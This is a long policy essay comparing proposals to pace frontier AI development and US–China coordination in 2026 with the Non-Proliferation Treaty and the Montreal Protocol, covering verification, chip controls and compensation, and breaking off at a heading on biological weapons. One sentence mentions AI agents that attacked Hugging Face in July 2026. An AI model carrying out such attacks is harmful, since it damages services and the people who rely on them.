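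Trump and Xi met again in November, in Shenzhen. Washington had tightened its chip restrictions shortly before, so the government raising safety with Xi was also adding to the measures his officials called containment. Trump spoke against global regulation of AI. Xi called for coordination on safety, and there was talk of joint guardrails. Neither leader committed his country to a limit on the pace or size of AI development.

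China's leaders did not express concern about AI only to impress foreigners. ABC News reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, had called in an article for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal, published an article on AI as a threat to human survival. The Party uses *Qiushi* to instruct its own officials, so an article there is better evidence of what the leadership takes seriously than a speech to foreign diplomats. An article is not a policy, though, and a government that believes AI threatens survival can still conclude that it must lead the field to be safe. Amodei drew a similar conclusion for the United States.

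### The essays of 30 November and the Hong Kong forum

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), which describes his international proposal as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In the September essay, his outline of global coordination had mentioned authoritarian governments and verification, and he had made the case for export controls elsewhere. The sequel put coordination and controls in one sentence, after two and a half months of Chinese complaints about this combination. He welcomed the hotline in a footnote.

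Most of the sequel concerns American law. Amodei wants legislation that requires risk assessment, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, sets a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and paces frontier development. He calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the White House had advocated similar steps across the industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence. The American government was thus willing to encourage oversight at home while it opposed rules made abroad.

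Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. According to The Next Web, they wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. A limit on capability could apply to Chinese and American companies on the same terms and would not by itself hold back a company still below it, so it is easier to reconcile with catching up than a limit on speed.

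Amodei's sequel disappointed some of the people who most wanted a slowdown. The AI Futures Project (2026), a group that publishes forecasts and plans for advanced AI, objects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Amodei seems to think the United States can make the risk very small mostly on its own. The group believes that safety would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. It wants the United States to pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard for an international deal. Measures to slow China would follow only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

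The disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, the United States might manage with its lead and some luck, and can risk antagonising Beijing. If the research takes many years, no plausible set of chip controls will provide enough time, and China's consent becomes essential. The order of events matters for the same reason. Restricting a rival before asking for its cooperation gives it grounds to distrust the request. Pausing first is better evidence of good faith, but the country that pauses gives up some of its lead before it knows whether its rival will cooperate.

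On 2 December, at a forum in Hong Kong, Chinese advisers rejected slowing frontier AI development. This was the plainest Chinese refusal in the whole period, and it came after the hotline, the Shenzhen meeting and the *Qiushi* article. Advisers do not speak for the government, so Beijing could still take a different position in a negotiation. But a Chinese official who favoured a slowdown would have had little reason to let them speak so firmly just after two American companies had renewed the proposal.

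### What Beijing has accepted and refused

By December, Beijing had agreed to a channel for incidents, Xi had endorsed human control of AI, and the Party had published a warning about survival, but China had not agreed to slow AI development. Chinese officials took the danger more seriously while still using the language of containment and discrimination, which suggests that this language had not kept them from recognizing the danger. Their behavior fits better with a government that accepts any measure that doesn't set it back in the AI race.

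The United States also agreed to the hotline and refused binding limits. Because Washington had already refused, Beijing lost nothing by refusing too, so its refusal shows little about what it would do if it were the only holdout. Amodei's plan could not test that, since no American government backed it and it kept the chip controls in place whatever China did.

The plan might have failed over verification even if both governments had supported it. Amodei relies on evaluators who can watch a company train its models, and Chatham House has argued that China cannot accept outside access to training. DeepSeek probably would not admit METR's staff, and Anthropic probably would not admit Chinese evaluators while it asks Washington for help against the theft of its weights. Each country could appoint evaluators for its own companies, but then each would have to trust the other's. Joint guardrails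 on a few dangerous uses would need less access than a limit on speed, because evaluators could test a finished model for those uses.

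## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Amodei's plan asked China to slow down while the United States stayed ahead. The American government made a comparable offer to the Soviet Union in June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material. The authority would inspect all countries, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would destroy its bombs only after the system was working.

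The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed first and controls discussed afterwards. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks produced no agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Researchers disagree about why the plan failed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Among them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. The Soviet suspicion was reasonable, because the United States would still have known how to build a bomb after scrapping its stock, and the Soviet Union would not.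 But Stalin was already spending heavily on a bomb and might have refused any offer that required him to stop. China's reply to Amodei leaves the same doubt about whether it would accept a fairer offer.

Boudreaux and colleagues think a treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It is openly unequal and now has 191 parties.

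### The bargain, article by article

The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has since built nuclear weapons. The five have lighter duties than other members.

| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
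|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not give anyone nuclear weapons or help others to make them | Must not acquire or make them |
| III | No duty to admit inspectors, though all five have volunteered some civilian sites | Must place all their civilian nuclear material under inspection |
| IV | Share the right to peaceful nuclear energy; those able to help others should do so | Have a right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" |
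| VI | Must negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming | Same duty, though they have no weapons to give up |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, carries out the inspections. Its magazine, the IAEA Bulletin (2005), describes the arrangement as a system of rewards and benefits in return for forgoing nuclear weapons.

Complaints about inequality shaped these terms. The superpowers' early drafts focused on stopping the spread of weapons. At the Geneva disarmament talks, a group of non-aligned countries that included India, Mexico, Brazil and Nigeria insisted on a balance of obligations, and Mexico proposed much of what became Articles IV and VI. In June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and most of the countries that would have to forgo nuclear weapons under it voted in favour.

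But the two sides' promises are not equally firm. Inspectors can check whether Japan or Nigeria has diverted uranium, but nobody can check whether the United States has negotiated in good faith. Article VI sets no deadline, and Article IV does not say how much technology anyone must share.

### How China stopped objecting

In the 1960s China denounced the treaty as a fraud by which the two superpowers meant to keep their nuclear monopoly. It stayed outside for more than twenty years and openly called the treaty discriminatory. But the discrimination favoured China, which had tested its first bomb in October 1964, before the treaty's cut-off date, and so could join at any time as one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

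China came to accept the treaty gradually. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and promised that year not to help other countries get nuclear weapons, although American officials believed it had recently given Pakistan a weapon design. In August 1991 Premier Li Peng told Japan's visiting prime minister that China had decided in principle to join the treaty. It acceded in March 1992.

When China joined the treaty, it repeated part of its old complaint. Its statement called non-proliferation a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons, not an end in itself, and asked all nuclear powers to promise never to use them first. Nobody had rewritten the treaty to meet China's objections, yet the charge of discrimination did not keep China out once its government wanted to join.

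Evan Medeiros's *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), a history of China's non-proliferation policy, gives much of the credit for the wider change to American diplomacy, including the prospect of trade and the threat of sanctions. But trade does little to explain why China joined the treaty when it did. The United States and China had signed a civilian nuclear agreement in 1985, but Congress tied it to China's record on proliferation, and it took effect only in 1998. As an IAEA member, China also had access to the agency's assistance before it joined the treaty.

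Concern for status explains the timing better. Western governments had shunned Beijing after its soldiers killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and Japan's prime minister was the first leader of a major industrial democracy to visit afterwards. France announced in June 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five outside the treaty. The treaty also benefited China's security, because it prohibited Japan, South Korea and Taiwan from building bombs and left China free to keep its own. That advantage was decades old by then, so it probably explains why China found joining acceptable more than why it joined in 1992.

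Joining the treaty required little of China. It had to stop helping other countries obtain nuclear weapons, which was a real restriction, and American officials accused it of breaking that promise in the 1990s. But it did not have to reduce its arsenal, stop enlarging it or open its weapons plants to inspection. The case shows that China dropped the charge of discrimination when it could join as a recognised nuclear-weapon state. It does not show that China will accept a limit on its own capabilities once others treat it with respect.

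### Why India still refuses

India had a better claim to be a victim of the cut-off date. It had no bomb in 1968 and had fought a war in 1962 with China, which the treaty would recognise as a nuclear power. Indian diplomats asked Washington, Moscow and London for protection against a nuclear attack but got nothing they considered reliable. They also objected that the treaty restrained countries without nuclear weapons far more than those with them. India abstained in the General Assembly vote on the treaty and never signed it. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998, after which its foreign-policy adviser Jaswant Singh published an essay against "nuclear apartheid".

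India gave reasons of both principle and security for staying out of the treaty. In 2009 Prime Minister Manmohan Singh said that India would be willing to join as a nuclear-weapon state, which would have raised India's status without changing that of any non-nuclear country. This suggests that India objected largely to its own status, which the treaty gave it no way to change.

The offer of benefits did not persuade India to sign the treaty, but it did persuade India to accept some inspection. After 2005 the United States offered civilian nuclear trade if India separated its civilian plants from its military ones. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, and in 2008 the main supplier countries exempted it from their rule against selling to countries that refuse full inspection. India therefore kept its weapons and still received much of what Article IV offers to countries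 that renounce them, while Brazil and Egypt had accepted full inspection to qualify.

Brazil shows that a country can also come to accept the treaty on its original terms. Its governments called the treaty discriminatory for three decades, but it joined in 1998 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. By then civilian government had replaced military rule, and Brazil and Argentina had agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Brazil's interest in a bomb had faded, and its complaint about the treaty was not enough on its own to keep it out.

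### Whether the treaty kept countries from the bomb

Few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons, and even fewer have succeeded, but that does not establish that the treaty is the reason. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains the difficulty by imagining different kinds of members. One country never wanted the bomb and signs because it gives up nothing and gains access to technology. Another wants the bomb but signs under pressure, and inspections then stop it from building one. A third signs under one government and regrets it under the next. All three look alike in the data, and any country that wants a bomb has reason to pretend to be the first kind.

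Six of thirteen earlier statistical studies associated the treaty with less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to account for differences between the countries that join and those that don't. They estimated each country's probability of ratifying in each year, matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures, and compared how often the two groups sought nuclear weapons. They estimated the annual probability of seeking nuclear weapons at 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

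The matching cannot correct for motives that governments hide, as CSIS points out, although a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result. Weapons programmes are also secret and few, so reclassifying one or two can change a finding. The study is the best statistical evidence that the treaty restrains countries, but it is much less certain how much of the sixfold gap the treaty caused.

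The treaty's inspections have a mixed record. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* reports that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and that only North Korea has withdrawn. But Iraq, a party to the treaty, secretly acquired enrichment technology in the 1980s and was probably only a few years from a rudimentary bomb when war interrupted its work. By 1992, when the United States mobilised international action against North Korea, IAEA analysts thought the country had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Both governments hid work from inspectors, who at the time mostly visited sites that countries had declared.

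### Whether peaceful help spread weapons

Article IV rests on the belief that rich countries can share nuclear technology without spreading nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this with more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists and supplying research reactors raised the risk. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found a similar association for one kind of IAEA aid, technical help with making and processing nuclear fuel.

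*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) found that countries with a nuclear energy programme, meaning a power reactor finished or under construction, were not significantly more likely than others to seek a nuclear weapon, or to obtain one if they tried. Between 1945 and 2009, twenty-eight countries had such programmes without ever pursuing a weapon. Of the seventeen countries that pursued one after 1954, only five had started an energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running.

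These results conflict less than they appear to, because Fuhrmann counted agreements of many kinds, while Miller counted only power stations. India's 1974 explosion used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The reactor used American heavy water and was not inspected. This case supports Fuhrmann's worry, but Miller's measure leaves it out because the reactor generated no electricity. Neither study can easily rule out that governments already considering a bomb sought help.

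Miller also explains why energy programmes did not lead to weapons more often, and this explanation matters more for AI than the averages do. A country that builds a nuclear power station attracts inspectors and spies, and comes to depend on foreign fuel. When he wrote, thirty-one countries ran nuclear power stations, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those belonged to the same group of suppliers. A government that broke its promises risked losing the fuel for its power stations. Hymans (2011), in a study that draws on Tito's Yugoslavia, goes further and argues that civil cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" the growth of developing countries' weapons capacities.

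So the benefits did more to prevent proliferation when they left the recipient dependent. Supplier governments understood this early. A 1957 American policy paper argued that leadership in peaceful atomic energy would win acceptance for inspections. In the 1970s the United States wholly or partly stopped sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or secured tighter safeguards on them. Enrichment and reprocessing can make both reactor fuel and bomb material, so a country that wanted to be independent in nuclear energy had to master the steps that suppliers were most determined to keep from it.

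### The quarrels over technology and disarmament

Developing countries resent this export policy because they had no vote on it. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on conditions of sale. In 1992 it began to require buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves. The rule made sense as a precaution, and parties to the treaty already had to accept such inspection. But governments that had negotiated for technology "without discrimination" could buy only what the exporters allowed. Iran has cited the right in Article IV to defend its enrichment of uranium, while its opponents say that the right depends on honouring the ban on weapons.

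China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. In 2016 it led the opposition to India's application, arguing that members should have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China itself had once called discriminatory.

The complaint about Article VI is simply that the nuclear powers have not disarmed. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so the non-nuclear countries could no longer threaten to let it lapse. The United States and Russia have cut their arsenals deeply since the Cold War, but all five nuclear powers are modernising their weapons, and China is expanding its arsenal. Brazil has cited the lack of disarmament as a reason for refusing the stricter inspections that the IAEA introduced after the discoveries in Iraq. This is probably the clearest harm that the charge of discrimination has done in the treaty's history. The charge made it harder to tighten the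 rules voluntarily, though it did not stop countries from joining or make them leave.

These disputes came up at the treaty's five-yearly review conference in New York in spring 2026, which ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the last obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on the sentence, but Iran refused it and wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA inspection. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, saw no consensus and never put the text forward.

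Even if Iran and the United States had agreed, the document would have required little of the nuclear powers. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators cut or weakened, including no first use, which China has advocated since 1964, and criticism of the expansion of arsenals. They also removed references to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the nuclear powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks.

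China's conduct at the conference is a better guide to its attitude towards limits than its accession to the treaty in 1992. When the American delegation called for arms control talks among all five nuclear-weapon states, the Chinese delegate, Sun Xiaobo, said that China had no interest in them and that the United States was trying to shift onto others its "special and primary responsibilities" as the country with the largest arsenal. China will accept rules that keep other countries from getting the bomb, but it declines to limit its own arsenal while a rival's is larger. For the same reason, it would probably reject an AI agreement that asked it to stop where it stood, behind the United States.

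Still, the treaty has survived more than half a century of complaints. After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded reporters that its legal obligations remained in force. She said that non-proliferation and disarmament were "two sides of the same coin", and that nuclear powers were wrong to expect one without the other. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) found that rhetorical support for the treaty was still strong but follow-through was weak. Governments stay in an unequal arrangement they resent probably because most of them would not want their neighbours to leave.

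### Uranium and computer chips

Several draft AI agreements borrow the treaty's exchange of restraint for shared benefits. The nuclear bargain depended on physical facts about the bomb, and only some of them have parallels in AI.

The bottleneck in building a nuclear bomb is fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips. Chip factories, like uranium enrichment plants, are few and expensive, and Hatz reports that many researchers therefore see controlling chips as the best available way to limit dangerous AI. But the amount of plutonium in a bomb has not changed much in decades, while developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of AI ability. A compute cap that kept a dangerous skill out of reach this year might not do so two years later. Governments would have to keep lowering the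 cap, and the dispute over stricter nuclear inspections suggests this could be hard once some parties feel cheated.

Uranium is easier to inspect than chips because inspectors can weigh it, seal it, film it and detect traces of it on surfaces. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, acknowledge that a small hidden stock of chips would be hard to find because chips are not radioactive. A data centre large enough for frontier training would be easier to find because it draws as much power as a city. Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, thinks hardware-based checks could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, if engineers develop the methods in time. Inspectors would still need to know what the chips were computing, and China objects to outside access to training. The treaty is a poor precedent here because it never required China or the other four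 recognised nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors, and the countries that most need inspecting for AI are in a similar position to those five.

The weights of a trained model have no nuclear parallel, because a thief can copy them at will and leave the original in place, whereas a thief who steals plutonium gets only one batch and the owner can notice the loss. Once a developer publishes dangerous weights, limiting chips does much less good, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

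The separation of peaceful from dangerous uses matters most to poorer countries. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent, while weapons designers prefer about 90 percent, and an inspector can measure the difference. A country can also buy electricity from a reactor without owning an enrichment plant. Suppliers could therefore give Bangladesh a power station and keep enrichment, the dangerous step, to themselves. AI has no comparable measure for separating the two uses. A software company in Dhaka would want the same coding and reasoning ability that underlies Mythos Preview's hacking.

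The closest AI equivalent of imported reactor fuel is a hosted model, which customers use over the internet without holding the weights. The owner can filter dangerous requests and cut off a customer who breaks the rules, much as fuel suppliers could. By Miller's reasoning, this dependence would help enforce a limit. Chinese writers describe the same dependence as the harm done by the AI divide, and the American order of June 2026 showed that the supplying country can cut off customers who have broken no rule. Under the nuclear treaty, a customer could at least stockpile fuel for several years. An AI bargain built on hosted models would need a comparable guarantee of supply, and no government has offered one.

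Renouncing the bomb was also easier than renouncing AI would be. In 1968 most countries had no use for nuclear weapons, could not afford them and feared that their neighbours would get them. Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger, while governments still disagree about AI's worst risks. A country that gives up frontier AI might also be giving up future industries. Private companies would resist more too, because AI companies build frontier models to sell, whereas the companies that helped to make the first American bombs worked under government contract and control. A ban on a narrow use of AI, such as designing biological weapons, would be closer to what countries accepted in the treaty, because governments could renounce that use without losing much they wanted.

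## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, changed it less than three years after agreeing on it to satisfy countries that objected to its terms. China and India then joined. Researchers disagree about whether the two countries joined because rich countries offered money or because members threatened to stop trading with non-members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was not rewritten to satisfy the countries that called it discriminatory.

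The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could drift up to the layer and destroy it. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and electronics because they were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. Scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole in the layer in 1985. Two years later, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve the production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

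### Why China and India stayed out in 1987

China and India had done little of the damage to the ozone layer. In 1986 the United States consumed 364,000 tons of the controlled chemicals, weighted by their effect on ozone, while China consumed 46,600 and India 2,390. Substitutes would cost more than CFCs, and millions of Chinese and Indian families were about to buy their first refrigerator.

*Article 5* of the original 1987 text, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year delay its cuts by ten years. India used about 3 grams per person, so its use could grow a great deal during the delay. But afterwards each country had to cut from its own average for 1995 to 1997, or from 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. If India's average had been close to its 1994 level, it would have had to come down to about 4 grams per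 person, while Americans would have kept about 750 grams each.

India therefore had a good case when its delegate said in 1990 that the original text "discriminated against developing countries". The delegate of another developing country, which had already joined, complained that the country's CFC quota forced it to turn investors away. But the complaint did not keep most developing countries out. The attendance list in the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) includes more than twenty that had joined before there was a fund, among them Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Kenya.

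China and India could hold out because the treaty would fail without them. They had nearly 40 percent of the world's people, and as their incomes grew, their increasing use of refrigerators could have cancelled out everyone else's cuts. Kenya, with far fewer people, could have made the same complaint and got much less for it. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, told the same meeting that there could be no meaningful Protocol without incentives for countries like China and India.

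### What the parties offered in London

The parties met in London in June 1990 and amended the treaty. The table compares the original terms for CFCs with the new ones in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990) and the meeting's other decisions.

| | 1987 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries' CFCs | Halve by 1998 | End by 2000 |
| Developing countries' CFCs | Ten-year delay, then halve from a 1995–97 baseline | Ten-year delay, then end by 2010 |
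| Money | A general promise to help arrange aid | A fund of $160 million for three years, and up to $80 million more |
| Technology | A general promise to ease access | "Every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions" |
| If the help falls short | No provision | A country can report this, which suspends action against it until the parties decide what to do |

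The Multilateral Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of obeying the treaty. If a refrigerator factory in India has to replace its production line, the Fund can pay for new equipment, patent fees and retraining, minus whatever the factory saves by the change. Rich countries contribute according to the UN budget scale, up to 25 percent for any one country, and the money must be in addition to their ordinary aid. The United States owed about $13 million a year at first. The Fund's rules make the extra $80 million available "when more countries become Parties" without naming any, but the OECD reports that it was meant for China and India.

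Developing countries also share control of the Fund. They hold seven of the fourteen seats on the committee that runs it, developed countries hold the other seven, and a majority of either group can block a decision.

Developing countries got less than they wanted on technology. They had asked for "preferential and non-commercial terms", and one delegate pointed out that rich countries could ban exports of harmful technology but claimed they could not guarantee exports of harmless technology. Governments did not own the patents, so they could only promise to try to get the technology transferred on favorable terms. The Multilateral Fund partly solved the problem by paying the royalties.

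In 1990 the parties kept the existing delay for low consumers and extended it to more chemicals. They also replaced the 50 percent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out, a less obvious change that probably mattered as much to the charge of discrimination. Because every country had to reach zero, past use no longer affected a country's final limit. The new text required more of India than the old one had, but it no longer left Americans with a permanent allowance nearly two hundred times larger.

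After the parties adopted the amendment, India's delegate said that it "met many of their concerns" and that she would recommend it to her government. She did not say which changes had met those concerns. China's delegate also promised to recommend ratification. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

### What the Fund has paid, and what happened to CFCs

The Multilateral Fund reports that its budget rose to $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and reached a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Its web page *Pioneering environmental change* lists $5.14 billion in total pledges from 1991 to 2025, of which the Fund had paid out $3.90 billion. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries.

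At first, use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose in the countries the treaty was helping. Between 1986 and 1994, China's consumption nearly doubled and India's almost tripled, as the rules allowed, while American consumption fell to nothing. In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre (2000) still thought it was unclear whether large developing countries would refuse to stop when their turn came, and saw that risk as a direct result of the way the treaty had attracted them. They did stop, and the Fund reports that the countries it supports no longer use CFCs. The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that the world had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

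The parties have since extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they agreed on $695 million for the Fund's next three years, of which only $360 million is new money. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks that the parties' own expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. Rich countries have less reason to be generous once nearly every country has joined the treaty, so a government offered a similar deal on AI might well want its money earlier.

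### Payments or trade bans

Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes China's and India's ratification to the negotiations that produced the Fund and the rules on technology transfer. On this reading, the two countries joined because the rich countries agreed to their terms.

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, a comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, the economist Barrett (2008) accepts that the payments helped but calls the trade restriction the main incentive. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members from January 1990 and stop exporting to them from January 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Each new member shrank the market left to non-members, so staying out became more expensive. Barrett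 argues that the threat was enough and members never had to carry it out, but this is truer of the products than of the chemicals, since the OECD dates the import ban on the chemicals from 1990.

South Korea is the best example for Barrett's argument. Its production of the chemicals was growing fast, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of giving them up far exceeded what the Fund was expected to provide. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, mostly made with CFC solvents, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European customers. It joined in 1992. A year later, the members decided that banning goods merely made with CFCs was impractical, so the threat that mattered most to South Korea was never carried out.

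The trade bans explain less about China and India. The 1987 text already included import bans, yet both countries stayed out for three years. Both made it clear that they would join only if they got enough money, and both joined after they were offered it. But the timing also fits Barrett's account, because the London amendment strengthened the trade threat as well as offering money. The 1987 text had barred only developing-country members from exporting the chemicals to non-members. The amendment extended that ban to every member from 1993, and China and India joined shortly before it took effect. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, which draws on Barrett's work, reports that India joined both because it was losing customers for its CFCs and because it could expect payments.

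No government offered China money without also threatening trade restrictions, so the evidence cannot show whether money alone would have worked. The OECD study calls the factors "impossible to disaggregate", but it suggests that the Multilateral Fund brought in China and India, and that their membership shrank the market outside the treaty so much that nearly everyone else had to join. This is probably about right, although the study exaggerates when it claims that very few developing countries had joined before the 1990 London meeting. The Fund may have mattered more for China and India because of the size of their home markets, since a trade ban is more frightening to an exporter like South Korea than to a country with a billion potential customers of its own.

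Payments and penalties may also have depended on each other. Barrett warns that using harsh trade restrictions to support an unfair agreement would lack legitimacy and could start a trade war. Under the 1987 terms, India could call the trade bans another form of discrimination, but this was harder to argue after the terms were revised in London. Any country could also escape the bans by joining the protocol, or by showing that it kept to the limits without joining. The American chip quotas gave the countries subject to them no such way into the favoured group.

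### Why the bargain was cheap, and whether an AI bargain could be

Many of the AI treaty proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also pair benefits for members with trade restrictions on outsiders. DeSombre and Barrett both think the ozone problem was unusually easy to solve, though Barrett adds that it looks easy only in hindsight.

The Montreal Protocol regulated chemicals that had few producers. In 1990 its 60 members already accounted for over 90 percent of them. Frontier AI is at least as concentrated for now, with a handful of companies in the United States and China, but limiting supply works less well once a company publishes its model's weights. A leaking refrigerator needs fresh CFCs, so cutting the supply eventually ends their use, but a downloaded model can run for as long as anyone has a computer.

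DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, announced in October 1986 that it could sell substitutes in volume within five years if governments gave it a reason to. The companies that would lose the CFC market were best placed to win the market for substitutes, which gave them a reason to support the treaty. General AI ability has no substitute that is both equally useful and harmless. The nearest equivalent is a hosted model with safeguards, and the American companies that sell these would gain customers if a treaty stopped Chinese companies from giving model weights away. Delegates in London suspected that chemical companies would benefit in a similar way, and several said that protecting the environment should not let a few enterprises make "exorbitant profits".

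American industry predicted that replacing CFCs would be expensive, with some reason, since equipment worth more than $128 billion depended on them. The change turned out to be faster and cheaper than companies had claimed, and some electronics makers saved money. Forecasts of what AI limits would cost could be just as wrong. But compensation for AI limits would be harder to calculate. The extra cost of a refrigerator factory can be worked out, while nobody can put a figure on the industries that India might have built with a frontier model it never trained. Compensation would also be much larger. Everything that governments pledged to the Protocol's Multilateral Fund in 35 years would pay for about four of the 2025 national chip quotas, at the price CSIS gave for one.

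Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 on the basis of a theory and some alarming measurements, before anyone had shown that ozone loss was hurting people. By 1990 the delegates generally agreed that the data left no doubt. The extra ultraviolet light also reaches every country, whoever released the CFCs. A loss of control over AI would be shared in the same way, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 gave governments a concrete incident to point to, though they still disagree about what it meant. But Washington and Beijing both expect a military advantage from better AI, whereas more CFCs gave no country one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which treats the Protocol as a possible model, concedes that AI moves faster, involves more varied actors and sharpens competition more directly.

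Atmospheric measurements also helped with verification, because scientists can compare them with the production that members report. At Kigali the parties discussed a mismatch between measured levels of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, and the emissions that countries report. Other countries could not detect a hidden AI training run this way, because it leaves no trace in the air.

Some AI limits fit the London pattern better than others. A ban on models that help design biological weapons would set the same level, zero, for every country. A cap on each country's computing power, based on what it holds now, would repeat the 1987 baseline.

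The Fund's method would also suit some countries better than others. In 1990 China was a poor latecomer that wanted help paying to convert its factories, and Kenya and Indonesia are in a similar position in AI today. China is now one of the two leading AI producers, and $80 million would not interest it. A closer precedent for Washington and Beijing is the dispute before 1987 between the United States and the European Community, the two big CFC producers. The Americans, who had already banned CFCs in most spray cans, proposed limits on use, while the Europeans preferred to limit production capacity. They settled the dispute by controlling both production and consumption, so that neither region's companies would gain much advantage over the other's.

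## Biological weapons controls and the pandemic agreement

The parties to the Montreal Protocol revised it within three years to satisfy countries that called its terms unfair. Governments have argued for more than thirty years over a similar complaint about biological weapons controls, and the charge of discrimination has probably held up a safety treaty more in this field than in any other. At the World Health Organization (WHO), developing countries make a related demand for a firm share of vaccines in return for samples of dangerous pathogens.

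### Why Articles III and X conflict

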